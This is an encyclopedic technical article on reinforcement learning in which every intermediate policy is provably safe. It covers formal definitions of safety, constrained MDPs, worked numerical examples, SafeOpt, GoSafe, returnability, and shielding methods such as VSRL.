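# Reinforcement learning in which every intermediate policy is provably safe

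## The objective and what "safe" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards for its actions. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment and takes an *action*, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. A *policy*, written π, specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training starts with an initial policy and changes it many times until the rewards are high. Mistakes by early policies do little harm in a simulator, but they have physical consequences when the policies run on a car or a robot arm. Researchers in *safe exploration* therefore look for training methods whose intermediate policies are all acceptable, including the clumsy early ones.

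The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists, as *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) sets out, of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. One run from a start state to the end is an episode. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it can expect to earn in an episode:

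J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

The symbol E stands for an average over everything random in the episode, which *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) lists as the start state, the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. The only goal in ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest J(π).

The agent normally does not know P, so it needs data, and some policy must control the system while the data are collected. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines on-policy learning as collecting data with the policy of the current training iteration. The agent runs π_0, uses the data to compute a slightly different π_1, runs that, and so on. Off-policy methods also reuse data from older policies, so they need fewer new episodes, but they still need some. If training takes place on the real system, every intermediate policy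 may therefore control that system for a while.

Training can do harm when an agent learns from rewards alone. A car, for example, gets a low reward for leaving too short a gap only after it has hit the vehicle in front. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) use a similar traffic example in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They also note that an agent with an accurate simulator or a very large stock of recorded data can train in a virtual environment without harming anyone. They argue, however, that such simulators are rare for robots and road vehicles, and that a policy trained in one still meets unfamiliar conditions when learning continues on the road.

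### The objective

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, put the demand in a compact form. (Their paper introduces Revel, a system that repeats formal verification as learning proceeds.) They define a *learning process* as the sequence of policies π_0, π_1, ..., π_m that training produces, and they ask for a learning process with two properties:

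π_m = the policy with the highest J(π) among all π for which Safe(π) holds

Safe(π_i) holds for every i from 0 to m

Here π_0 is the initial policy, m is the number of updates, and Safe(π) is either true or false for each policy π. Anderson and colleagues minimise a cost J, which is the same problem with the sign of J reversed.

The first property requires only that training end with the best safe policy, which may have a lower return than the best policy overall. The second requires every policy throughout training to be safe, whatever its return, so a process can satisfy it even while spending a long time on low-return policies.

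At i = 0 the second property is an assumption, because no data exist yet to establish it. Yang and colleagues argue that without prior knowledge of the environment, an agent can learn which transitions are dangerous only by trying them, which makes safe exploration almost impossible. Somebody therefore has to supply a *baseline policy* that is known to be safe before learning starts. For a car, this might be an engineer's cautious controller that keeps a long distance. For language models, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a fine-tuned reference model that already meets every harmlessness threshold by a margin.

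Safe(π_i) can be true without anyone knowing it, and a learner that runs an unchecked policy without causing harm has only been lucky. A method that meets the objective by design must therefore prove, from stated assumptions, that each policy is safe before running it. Such a proof is called a *certificate*. The formula also covers only the policies in the sequence, while some algorithms run extra trial variants between updates. Chen and colleagues extend the requirement to every policy that the algorithm executes to collect data, including trial variants. This broader requirement is more sensible because a collision does the same damage whichever kind of policy caused it.

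### Worst-case safety

Everything now depends on what Safe(π) means. Anderson and colleagues choose the strictest of the meanings in use. They mark some states as unsafe, S_U, and some as possible start states, S_0. They then add to the decision process a second description of the environment, P#, which contains no probabilities. For each state and action, P#(s, a) is the set of all next states that the model allows, and it must include everything that the real environment could do. The states that a policy can reach follow step by step:

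reach_1(π, S) = all states in P#(s, a), for every s in S and every action a that π might take in s

reach_{i+1}(π, S) = reach_1(π, reach_i(π, S))

The policy is worst-case safe if none of the sets reach_1(π, S_0), reach_2(π, S_0), and so on without end, contains a state from S_U.

In a small example of the recursion, one car follows another, and the state is the gap between them in metres. Each episode starts at 9 m, and a gap of zero or less is a collision. At each step the policy closes half the difference between the current gap and a target gap. The car in front may also brake, reducing the gap by up to 1 m more. With a target of 5 m, a gap of x becomes a gap between (x + 5)/2 − 1 and (x + 5)/2. The first reachable set runs from 6 m to 7 m, the second from 4.5 m to 6 m, and the third from 3.75 m to 5.5 m. The lower end keeps falling towards 3 m without reaching it, so this cautious policy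 is worst-case safe for any number of steps.

If the target is changed to 1 m, the lower ends of the reachable sets are 4, 1.5, 0.25 and −0.375. The fourth set contains collisions, so this policy is not worst-case safe. The result is the same whether the car in front brakes often or once in a million steps, because P# contains no information about frequency. Anderson and colleagues want this because, they argue, even a very improbable unsafe action in robotics can set off a chain of failures that causes serious human harm and large financial losses.

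The weak point is P#. If the car in front can brake harder than the model allows, the proof does not apply to the real road. An engineer can guard against this by making the sets in P# larger, but larger sets also rule out more policies that would have been safe in practice.

### A limit on expected cost

The most common alternative keeps the probabilities. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds to the reward a second signal c(s, a) that counts harm, and a limit d on its expected total:

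C(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ], and Safe(π) means C(π) ≤ d

C(π) is the policy's *safety cost*, and d − C(π) is its *margin*. Several papers state the constraint in reverse, as a benefit that must stay above a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts the safety cost formulation among the most popular and points to a mathematical reason. The safety cost has the same structure as the return, so if their discount factors are equal, a weighted sum of the two is also the return of an ordinary problem.

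The limit applies to the total over an episode, so a single step may contribute a lot to it. This suits some kinds of harm. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that may draw a lot of power for a moment but must not empty its battery. A limit on each step would rule out that harmless burst.

The same feature is harder to accept for collisions. Suppose that the bolder policy, with the 1 m target, runs for episodes of four steps, and that at each step the car in front independently brakes by the full metre with probability 0.1 and otherwise does not brake. Let c be 1 at a step that ends in a collision and 0 elsewhere, without discounting. The cars collide exactly when the front car brakes at both the third and the fourth step, so C(π) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the limit is d = 0.02, the policy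 is safe in the CMDP sense, with a margin of 0.01, even though it crashes in about ten of every thousand episodes. If a short gap earns more reward, an optimiser using the CMDP definition will select this policy over the cautious one.

An expected-cost limit does give some protection against rare disasters. If c counts visits to unsafe states, the probability that an episode contains any such visit is at most the expected number of visits, so a limit of 0.02 on the expected count caps the probability of entering an unsafe state at 2%. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the two kinds of constraint. However, a policy can keep the probability below 2% and still exceed the limit on the expected count. If a robot slides into a forbidden area with probability 0.01 and stays there for ten steps, its expected count is 0.1, five times the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement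 Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats a limit on the probability of collision as a separate kind of constraint, because an expected-cost limit with a suitable cost signal can imply it but is not equivalent to it.

Setting d = 0 comes close to worst-case safety, because if the cost is never negative, C(π) = 0 means that the probability of harm is zero. But several CMDP methods need a baseline policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. The assumptions in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) exclude d = 0 for this reason.

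### Safety with high probability

Both definitions so far take the environment, or a trustworthy model of it, as given. A learner that estimates C(π) from a few hundred episodes may have seen an unusually calm few hundred. Most guarantees for unknown environments therefore take a third form:

Pr[ Safe(π_i) holds for every i from 0 to m ] ≥ 1 − δ

The number δ is the permitted chance that the data mislead the learner at some point in the run, whereas d limits the chance of harm within an episode. If δ = 0.05 and d = 0.02 in the car example, then in at least 95% of training runs, every policy collides in at most 2% of its episodes. The remaining runs have no guarantee. Worst-case safety can also have a δ, for instance when the set P# comes from measurements and contains the true behaviour only with high probability.

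The quantifier belongs inside the brackets. A bound that holds for each update separately, with failure probability δ′, gives only 1 − Kδ′ for K updates together, and this is the form of the result that Mestres and colleagues prove. With a thousand updates and δ′ = 0.001 the bound is zero. To keep δ at 0.05 over the run, each update needs δ′ = 0.00005. Fortunately this is cheap. In their bound the number of episodes per update grows with the logarithm of 1/δ′, and going from 0.05 to 0.00005 multiplies it by about 2.6 at most. (What they bound in this way is the size of any violation. To get none at all, they tighten the limit by the same amount.)

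### Weaker demands

Much of the literature on CMDPs guarantees less than safety for every policy, though the wording can obscure this. Suppose training alternates between two policies, one episode each, under the limit d = 0.02. Policy A has a safety cost of 0.03 and policy B has 0.01, so the average cost meets the limit even though policy A exceeds it.

| Demand | Condition | Does the alternating run meet it? |
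|---|---|---|
| Safe at the end | C(π_m) ≤ d | Yes, if B comes last |
| Safe on average | The mean of C(π_i) over the run is at most d | Yes |
| Safe in most episodes | The share of episodes with C(π_i) > d shrinks towards zero | No |
| Every policy safe | C(π_i) ≤ d for every i | No |

Requiring only the final policy to be safe is reasonable when training in a simulator, because only that policy acts in the real world. Requiring safety on average across episodes is more misleading, because episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it. Over 100 episodes, the excesses can sum to zero even though the policy in control was over the limit in 50 of them. Efroni and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this "error cancellations". Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observe that driving too carefully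 in one episode does not repair a car that hit a wall in the episode before. If the average is within the limit, a policy drawn at random from all those in the run meets the limit in expectation.

The alternating run is artificial, but real algorithms behave like it. Primal-dual methods penalize constraint violations and adjust the penalty's weight as violations appear, but the weight tends to overshoot in both directions. Müller and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method on a small random problem with five states, five actions and episodes of five steps. Its policies moved back and forth across the limit throughout the run, while the averaged error looked fine.

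Their remedy is to sum only the positive excesses, so that episodes below the limit can't offset those above it. In the alternating run, this sum is 0.5 after 100 episodes and grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If an algorithm keeps the sum growing more slowly than the number of episodes K, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount must go to zero. Müller and colleagues prove this for a modified primal-dual method, with a sum that grows at most like K^0.93. At a million episodes, K^0.93 is still 38% of K, before any constants, though the method did much better in their simulations than this bound guarantees.

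Where a single violation causes serious damage, even a vanishing share of unsafe episodes is too many. For such cases, Yu and colleagues require the sum of positive excesses to be zero with high probability, which amounts to requiring every policy to be safe. Müller and colleagues explain that they don't require this because their algorithm starts with no prior knowledge of the problem, and nobody can explore an unknown CMDP without violations unless further assumptions hold. Guarantees that cover every policy are therefore rare. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) compare seven algorithms that improve a policy by following estimated gradients. Five bound an average violation, one guarantees the last policy, and only the one they analyse themselves keeps every policy within the limit.

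## How the requirement changes the optimisation problem

A learner that seeks a high return can face three problems. In the *unconstrained* problem, it looks for the policy with the highest J(π) among all policies. In the *end-constrained* problem, the final policy must be the best one for which Safe(π) holds, but earlier policies need not be safe. The *always-safe* problem has the same goal for the final policy but also requires Safe(π_i) for every i.

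The end-constrained and always-safe problems therefore have the same solution in theory. They differ only in which policies the learner may run before reaching it, and sometimes this difference does not matter.

### When the demand costs nothing

Suppose an engineer knows the environment exactly and has unlimited computing power. She can work out the return and the safety of every policy without running any of them, so she can find the best safe policy at her desk. Her learning process has two members:

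π_0 = the baseline policy

π_1 = the best safe policy

This sequence has both properties that Anderson and colleagues require, with m = 1. Their definition doesn't limit how much a policy may change in one update, so it permits the single jump. Enough computing power is plausible for small problems. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) solved a constrained decision problem at every step of a simulation on a grid of 50 by 100 squares. Planning each step took roughly five to eleven seconds, depending on how much safety they required.

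The safety requirement starts to matter when the engineer lacks either the knowledge or the computing power. Without the knowledge, she has to collect data by running policies, and she can run only those she can already certify as safe. She may therefore be unable to collect the data needed to certify a better policy, because only a better policy would produce it.

Without enough computing power, a learner may be unable to prove that a policy is safe even when it has all the information the proof requires. Anderson and colleagues partly face this problem. They give the learner the full worst-case model P#, but they consider it infeasible to verify neural networks repeatedly during training. Their verifier instead checks simple linear controllers, and each proof covers a box of parameter values. A better controller outside the box may also be safe, but the learner can't run it until another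 proof covers it.

Once the data have to come from running policies, the three problems differ in these ways:

| | Unconstrained | End-constrained | Always-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Any | Any | Certified safe |
| Policies that may collect data | Any | Any | Certified policies only |
| Size of one update | No safety limit | No safety limit | Up to the edge of the certified set |
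| Best final policy the learner can hope for | Highest return of all | Best safe policy | Best policy it can safely reach, which may be worse |

### Learning about a risky action

In each round, a learner chooses between two actions. The safe action pays 0 and does no harm. The risky action pays 1 and does either one unit of harm or none. Its average harm is 0.4, but the learner knows only that the average lies between 0 and 1. The limit on expected harm is d = 0.2. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of taking the risky action, and

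J(π) = p, C(π) = 0.4p

The best safe policy has p = 0.5, where the expected harm just reaches the limit. An engineer who knew that the average harm was 0.4 would move straight from the baseline, p = 0, to this policy. The learner must allow for an average harm as high as 1, so at first it can certify only p = 0.2.

Running this policy produces risky trials, and these are evidence about the harm. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, converts the evidence into an upper bound. If the average harm over n risky trials is ĥ, then with confidence 1 − δ′ the true average is at most

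u = ĥ + √( ln(1/δ′) / (2n) )

and the learner can certify p = 0.2/u. Suppose for simplicity that ĥ is exactly 0.4 each time:

| Risky trials n | Upper bound u, one check at 95% | Certified p, one check | Certified p, whole run at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.522 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.439 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.412 | 0.485 | 0.47 |

The two middle columns apply to a single check made after a number of trials fixed in advance. The last column is for a learner that recalculates p after every risky trial, so it divides the permitted 5% equally among 10,000 checks (δ′ = 0.000005). This makes the bound about twice as wide, so the learner has to be more cautious throughout.

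In this example, the requirement slows learning and reduces the reward earned during it. If the learner raises p only at the rows of the table, using the single-check values, it needs about 500 rounds to collect its first 100 risky trials, about 2,350 more to reach 1,000 and about 19,700 more to reach 10,000. Over those 22,600 rounds it earns a total reward of 10,000, while the best safe policy would have earned about 11,300. An end-constrained learner could take the risky action every time and collect 10,000 trials in 10,000 rounds, but its expected harm would be 0.4 per round, twice the limit. Both learners eventually approach p = 0.5.

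*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) analyses a general form of this problem with any number of actions, unknown rewards and one action known to be safe. In each round, the algorithm assigns every action the highest reward and the highest cost consistent with the data so far. It then picks the mixture of actions with the highest assigned reward among those whose assigned cost is within the limit. With one constraint, there is always a best mixture that uses at most two actions, so it is quick to compute. The confidence bounds, like the last column above, hold for all actions and all rounds at once.

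How fast such a learner can progress depends on the baseline's margin. If the safe action did 0.1 units of harm on average, the learner could start with only p = 0.11, because p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.1 must not exceed 0.2. If the safe action did 0.2 units of harm, the learner could never try the risky action, even if the risky action's true harm were only 0.1 and the best safe policy took it every time. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, the reward lost in the worst case grows at least with the inverse square of the baseline's margin. In their simulations with four actions, their own algorithm lost more reward as they lowered the limit towards the safe action's average harm.

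The example depends heavily on what "safe" means. The limit applies to the policy's expected harm, so the learner can sometimes take an action that would break the limit if taken every time. Pacchiano and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that requires every chosen action to have an expected cost within the limit. That rule forbids the risky action, whose expected cost is 0.4, so the best safe policy earns nothing. Worst-case safety is just as strict here, since any p above zero makes harm possible.

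### When the best safe policy is out of reach

More data does not always close the gap. Let a policy be a single setting x between 0 and 10, such as how strongly a controller corrects errors, and let the return be J = x. The learner must run one setting at a time, and every setting it runs must be safe. Only the settings from 1 to 4 and from 7 to 9 are safe. The margin d − C peaks at 1.5 when x = 2.5 and at 1 when x = 8. It falls by 1 for every unit of x on both sides of each peak, and the two slopes meet at x = 5.5, where the margin is −1.5.

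The best safe policy is x = 9 and the baseline is x = 2. The learner does not know where the safe intervals are. It does know that the margin can't change by more than L = 1 per unit of x, and it can measure the margin of any setting it runs. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.)

At x = 2 the learner measures a margin of 1, which certifies every setting within a distance of 1, up to x = 3. At x = 3 the margin is again 1, so the certified set grows to x = 4. At x = 4 the margin is zero, so the set stops growing. No other setting in the lower interval can extend it, because x plus its margin never exceeds 4 there. The learner therefore stays at a return of 4 however many more trials it runs, although a safe policy with a return of 9 exists.

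In this example, the length of a permitted step is the margin divided by L, so steps shrink as the learner nears the limit. Several gradient methods have step-size rules based on the same idea. Underestimating L makes the steps too long. With L = 0.5 they would be twice as long, and after running x = 3 the learner would certify x = 5, which is unsafe.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, made this stepwise growth into a definition. Their problem has a single unknown function, which the learner must maximise while never sampling it below a threshold, so the margin of a setting is its value minus the threshold. Measurements are noisy, and the learner can know a value only to within some error ε. If S is a set of settings already certified, one more step of learning gives

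R_ε(S) = S, plus every x for which some x′ in S satisfies margin(x′) − ε − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0

Applying R_ε repeatedly from the baseline until it adds nothing new gives the *safely reachable set*. The best policy in this set is the *safely reachable optimum*. In the example with ε = 0.1, the set runs from 1.1 to 3.9, so the safely reachable optimum is 3.9. Sui and colleagues argue that no algorithm that learns the function only to within ε can certify a setting outside this set. They therefore measure their algorithm, SafeOpt, against the safely reachable optimum rather than the best safe policy.

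SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from a few noisy measurements and gives an error band around each prediction. Each round has the same steps:

1. Update the error bands with the latest measurement.
2. Certify every setting that is close enough to a certified one, using the lower edge of the error band as the value.
3. Among the certified settings, pick out those that could still be the best and those that could, on an optimistic reading, certify a new setting.
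4. Run whichever of these has the widest error band.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt runs is safe, and after a finite number of rounds its best guess is within ε of the safely reachable optimum. The proof assumes the user knows L and a bound on how irregular the function can be.

Step 3 includes settings that could expand the certified set because testing them helps the search get past local peaks. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always runs the certified setting with the highest optimistic value. They drew 100 random functions and started both methods from 100 different safe points on each. The simpler rule was about as safe, but its average return was lower because it sometimes stopped at a local peak. Getting past the peak would have required testing settings near the threshold with lower optimistic values, which the rule does not choose.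 A standard method with no safety rule found higher values than either but sampled a number of unsafe settings. The functions came from the model that SafeOpt assumes, so this was a favourable test. On recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, where a poor stimulation pattern can be painful, the standard method again broke the threshold quickly, but both cautious methods very rarely did.

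*BOATS* (2024), on the control of heat-driven sound oscillations, demonstrates the two-interval trap. The safe settings ran from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the best was 14. SafeOpt started in the lower interval and settled on the best setting there. It could have found 14 if its starting set had included nearby points. The choice of baseline can therefore determine the final result.

Later work has mostly accepted the weaker target of finding the best point in the reachable set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines reachability without a Lipschitz constant but still treats the reachable optimum as the natural objective. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also proves optimality only within the reachable set. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole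 policies for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). Its guarantee covers only safe policies that can be reached from a known safe policy along a continuous path of safe policies.

### Ways across the gap

The learner can avoid the trap if the limit applies to expected cost and it may choose a policy at random at the start of each episode. In the two-interval example, if the learner knows that no setting has a margin below −9, it can run x = 9 with probability 0.1 and the baseline otherwise, because the expected margin is at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. As in the first example, the learner will eventually find from the trials that x = 9 is safe. Under such a limit, any mixture of two safe policies is also safe, so the safe policies can't form separate regions. Separate regions can occur when every single setting must be safe, as in SafeOpt, or when the learner uses only deterministic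 policies, as in the work of Vignola and colleagues. Ni and Kamgarpour, who work with expected costs and randomised policies, prove under further assumptions that their method comes close to the best safe policy.

Another way to reach a separate safe region is to interrupt a trial before it does harm. SafeOpt cannot intervene once a trial begins, but harm on a robot usually takes a moment to develop, and a computer can monitor the state during that time. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) first explores the safe region around the baseline, as SafeOpt does. It then learns which states its known policies can recover from. After that, it tries policies from anywhere in the search space and switches to a known policy as soon as the state reaches the edge of the recoverable region.

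Baumann and colleagues used GoSafe to learn two controller parameters on a real pendulum that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. The first 20 trials used ordinary SafeOpt, and the next 100 mapped the recoverable states. In the global search that followed, the backup policy cut most trials short, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region containing a slightly better controller. They ran the whole procedure several times, and the pendulum never fell. A rival method that only discourages unsafe trials found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. On this machine, the guarantee therefore required more than a hundred extra trials and brought only a small gain.

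GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best safe policy only if that policy keeps the system inside the region from which the learned backups can recover. If the best controller must pass briefly through an unfamiliar state, GoSafe will interrupt it every time. The theory also assumes continuous monitoring, but the real sensors delivered 50 readings a second, so Baumann and colleagues had to trigger the backup early. In the always-safe problem, the executed policy is the candidate combined with the backup, which can be safe even when the candidate alone is not.

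### Being able to come back

SafeOpt assumes that one trial does not change the conditions of the next. A rover that rolls into a crater breaks this assumption, because it may never climb out. Moldovan and Abbeel built their earlier notion of safety around such cases. They noted that most exploration methods assume every state can be reached from every other, so any mistake can eventually be reversed. Most physical systems violate this assumption and would break before a learner had explored them reasonably well.

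Moldovan and Abbeel instead require *returnability*. An exploration policy is safe at level 0.98 if, when an operator recalls the system at a random time, some return policy would bring it back to its home state with probability at least 0.98. This probability covers both the randomness of the environment and the learner's uncertainty about it. A single return policy has to work well enough across all the possible environments, so it isn't enough for each one to contain a way back. If the way back goes left on one possible map and right on another, a rover may fail to return on either because it doesn't know which map is correct.

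Deciding whether any policy of this kind exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. They penalise every transition in proportion to how uncertain it is, compute the return policy with the best guaranteed chance of getting home, and then choose an exploration policy that keeps this chance high enough. Every policy that passes is safe at the chosen level, but the method may also reject safe policies, which again leaves a smaller set to choose from.

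They simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real height data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. The table gives the reduction in the rover's uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) after 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

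The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A safety requirement made exploration more productive here, although a looser requirement worked better than a strict one. When the required chance of safety was exactly 1, the rover could not explore at all. A rule that used only the average of the possible environments, with a required chance of 0.98, did as badly as no rule.

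A system may need both returnability and a safety threshold, because they protect against different dangers. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines them, again with a simulated Mars rover. A version that checked only the safety of each move soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. The combined method explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area, while a safe but less directed method explored only a small part of it in the same number of steps.

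Training in episodes removes the need for returnability, because each episode begins from a start state. But Vignola and colleagues point out that, for a physical system, this in effect means resetting the system by hand, which is difficult in practice.

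## A monitor fixed before learning starts: VSRL

GoSafe must determine by experiment which states its backup policies can recover from. An engineer with a worst-case model of the system can work this out before training begins. She can then let an untrained learner control the system, as long as a monitor checks every action first.

Suppose the state is a single number x, such as a cart's distance in metres from the middle of a track. At each step the cart moves according to

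x′ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

Here u is the action, w is an unpredictable disturbance and x′ is the next state. States with |x| > 1 are unsafe. The engineer writes a simple safe policy, u = −0.5x, which pushes the cart halfway back to the middle. From any x between −1 and 1, this gives x′ = 0.5x + w, which lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The interval [−1, 1] is therefore an *inductive invariant*: it contains the start states and excludes the unsafe ones, and the cart cannot leave it under the safe policy.

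The check on the learner's actions is the *monitor*. It accepts an action only if every possible next state lies in the invariant, which here means |x + u| ≤ 0.9. At x = 0.8, the action +0.05 leads to a state between 0.75 and 0.95, so it passes. The action +0.15 could take the cart to 1.05, so it fails, and the *shield* acts in its place. The shield is the safe policy, which here applies −0.4 and brings the cart to between 0.3 and 0.5. (Many papers use "shield" for the monitor and the safe policy together.)

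Safety follows by induction. The cart starts inside the invariant, and at each step either an accepted action or the shield keeps it there. The argument does not depend on how the learner chooses its proposals, so a network with random weights is as safe behind the monitor as a fully trained one.

### Early shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts the idea of a shield from work on verified control programs to learning agents. One example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy without being given the relationship between the heater's consumption and the water level.

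To build the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues treat control as a game against an environment that may do anything the model allows. They compute the invariant, which is the set of all states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, and permit exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another state in that set. For the tank, this took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. The invariant is smaller than the set of safe states. For example, the tank is not overflowing at 95 litres, but if the valve has just opened, no later action can rule out an overflow.

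Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, extend the approach to continuous motion. They model a car with differential equations and prove its controller safe in KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking such proofs. A companion tool turns the proved model into a monitor, a formula that a computer can evaluate at every step. A second monitor compares the car's observed motion with the equations to detect when the model no longer fits.

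They tested this on simulated cruise control with Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated future rewards. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 start states. The ordinary policy crashed from 10,492 of them, and the policy trained with monitors crashed from none. But the monitored policy lost track of the car in front from 12,375 start states and followed it properly from only 473.

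### Reading the state from images

Both of these methods need an exact description of the state, like the one a simulator supplies, so they cannot work from camera images alone. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a system called VSRL (Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning). Engineers prepare a proof and an object detector for it before learning starts.

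The proof establishes a statement of the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

Here init describes the start states, ctrl describes every action a cautious controller might take, and plant gives the equations of motion. The star means any number of repetitions. The formula means that a system that starts in init stays safe however many rounds of control and motion follow. The proof uses a condition J with three properties: init implies J, J implies safe, and one round that starts in J also ends in J. The interval [−1, 1] in the cart example has these properties.

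For a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle, the monitor's check is a single inequality. With speed v, maximum braking B and a time T between decisions, an acceleration a passes if

2B × (measured gap − error allowance) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

An acceleration a passes the monitor's check if the vehicle can accelerate at a until the next decision and still stop in time. Suppose the vehicle moves at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every half second. It needs 15 m to hold its speed for one more step and then stop, or 17.35 m if it accelerates at 2 m/s² during that step. If the measured gap is 16 m and could be wrong by 0.5 m, holding speed passes and accelerating fails. If the gap could be wrong by 1.5 m, both fail, so a less accurate detector leaves the learner fewer actions.

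The detector is a small neural network that finds the positions of the objects that matter for safety. Hunt and colleagues train it on synthetic pictures, which they make by pasting one image of each object onto a background at random positions and angles. The learner receives the whole camera image. In one of their games, the agent must collect crosses and avoid circles. The monitor needs only the positions of the agent and the circles, while the learner must learn to find the crosses itself.

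During training, the learner proposes an action, the detector extracts the positions and the monitor checks the action against them. If the action fails, VSRL picks uniformly at random from the actions that would have passed. The random pick often earns less reward than another safe action would. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) instead simulates the safe alternatives a few steps ahead to find a more rewarding one. This improved performance in grid-world tests while keeping the hard safety guarantee.

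### The safety theorem

Hunt and colleagues prove that every state VSRL reaches is safe, under four assumptions:

1. The detector places every safety-relevant object within a known distance ε of its true position, and the maximum number of such objects is known.
2. Every start state is safe, and after any sequence of safe actions at least one safe action remains.
3. The equations of motion allow everything that can really happen to those objects.
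4. The abstract description of the controller correctly covers the effects of the agent's actions.

The assumption about the detector is demanding, although they call these assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. It must hold for every image the agent encounters, and a detector that misses an obstacle altogether has no position error to bound. Hunt and colleagues chose their detector by its loss on a set of validation images, which measures typical accuracy and can't establish a worst case. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) replaces the fixed bound with error rates estimated from labelled data. This is easier to justify, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only with high probability and over a limited number of steps.

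The assumption about the equations of motion has a similar gap. VSRL leaves out Fulton and Platzer's second monitor, so it does not detect when the real system departs from the model. When Fulton and Platzer added an unmodelled 5% chance of a sudden shift in the distance between the cars, policies trained with their monitors crashed when started from between three and seven of the 12,848 start states.

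### Does learning reach the best safe policy?

The objective also requires the final policy to be the best safe one. Hunt and colleagues offer a second theorem for this: if a learner converges to the policy with the highest return in the original environment, the same learner combined with VSRL converges to the safe policy with the highest return.

The VSRL proof treats the filter as part of the environment. In this *wrapped* environment, an unsafe action has the same effect as a random safe one. Every safe policy has the same return as in the original environment, and every policy in the wrapped environment behaves exactly like some safe policy in the original. The highest return in the wrapped environment therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy in the original.

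This does not show that the learner will find it. Suppose there is one state with three actions. Action A gives a reward of 3 but is unsafe, B gives 2 and C gives 0. A trivial learner that always chooses A gets the highest return in the original environment, so it satisfies the theorem's condition. VSRL replaces A with B or C at random, which gives an average reward of 1, while the best safe policy gets 2. The theorem must also assume that the learner converges in the wrapped environment.

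Alshiekh and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their claim to algorithms that converge on every standard Markov decision process. The wrapped environment is also such a process, so these algorithms converge on it too. They also require the rule for replacing unsafe actions to stay fixed over time. Q-learning with a table meets the convergence requirement under the usual conditions, but PPO, the neural-network method in VSRL's experiments, has no general guarantee of finding the best policy. *RECREG* (2026) gives a direct proof for Q-learning behind a shield, including when the learner's estimate of which actions are safe is still improving.

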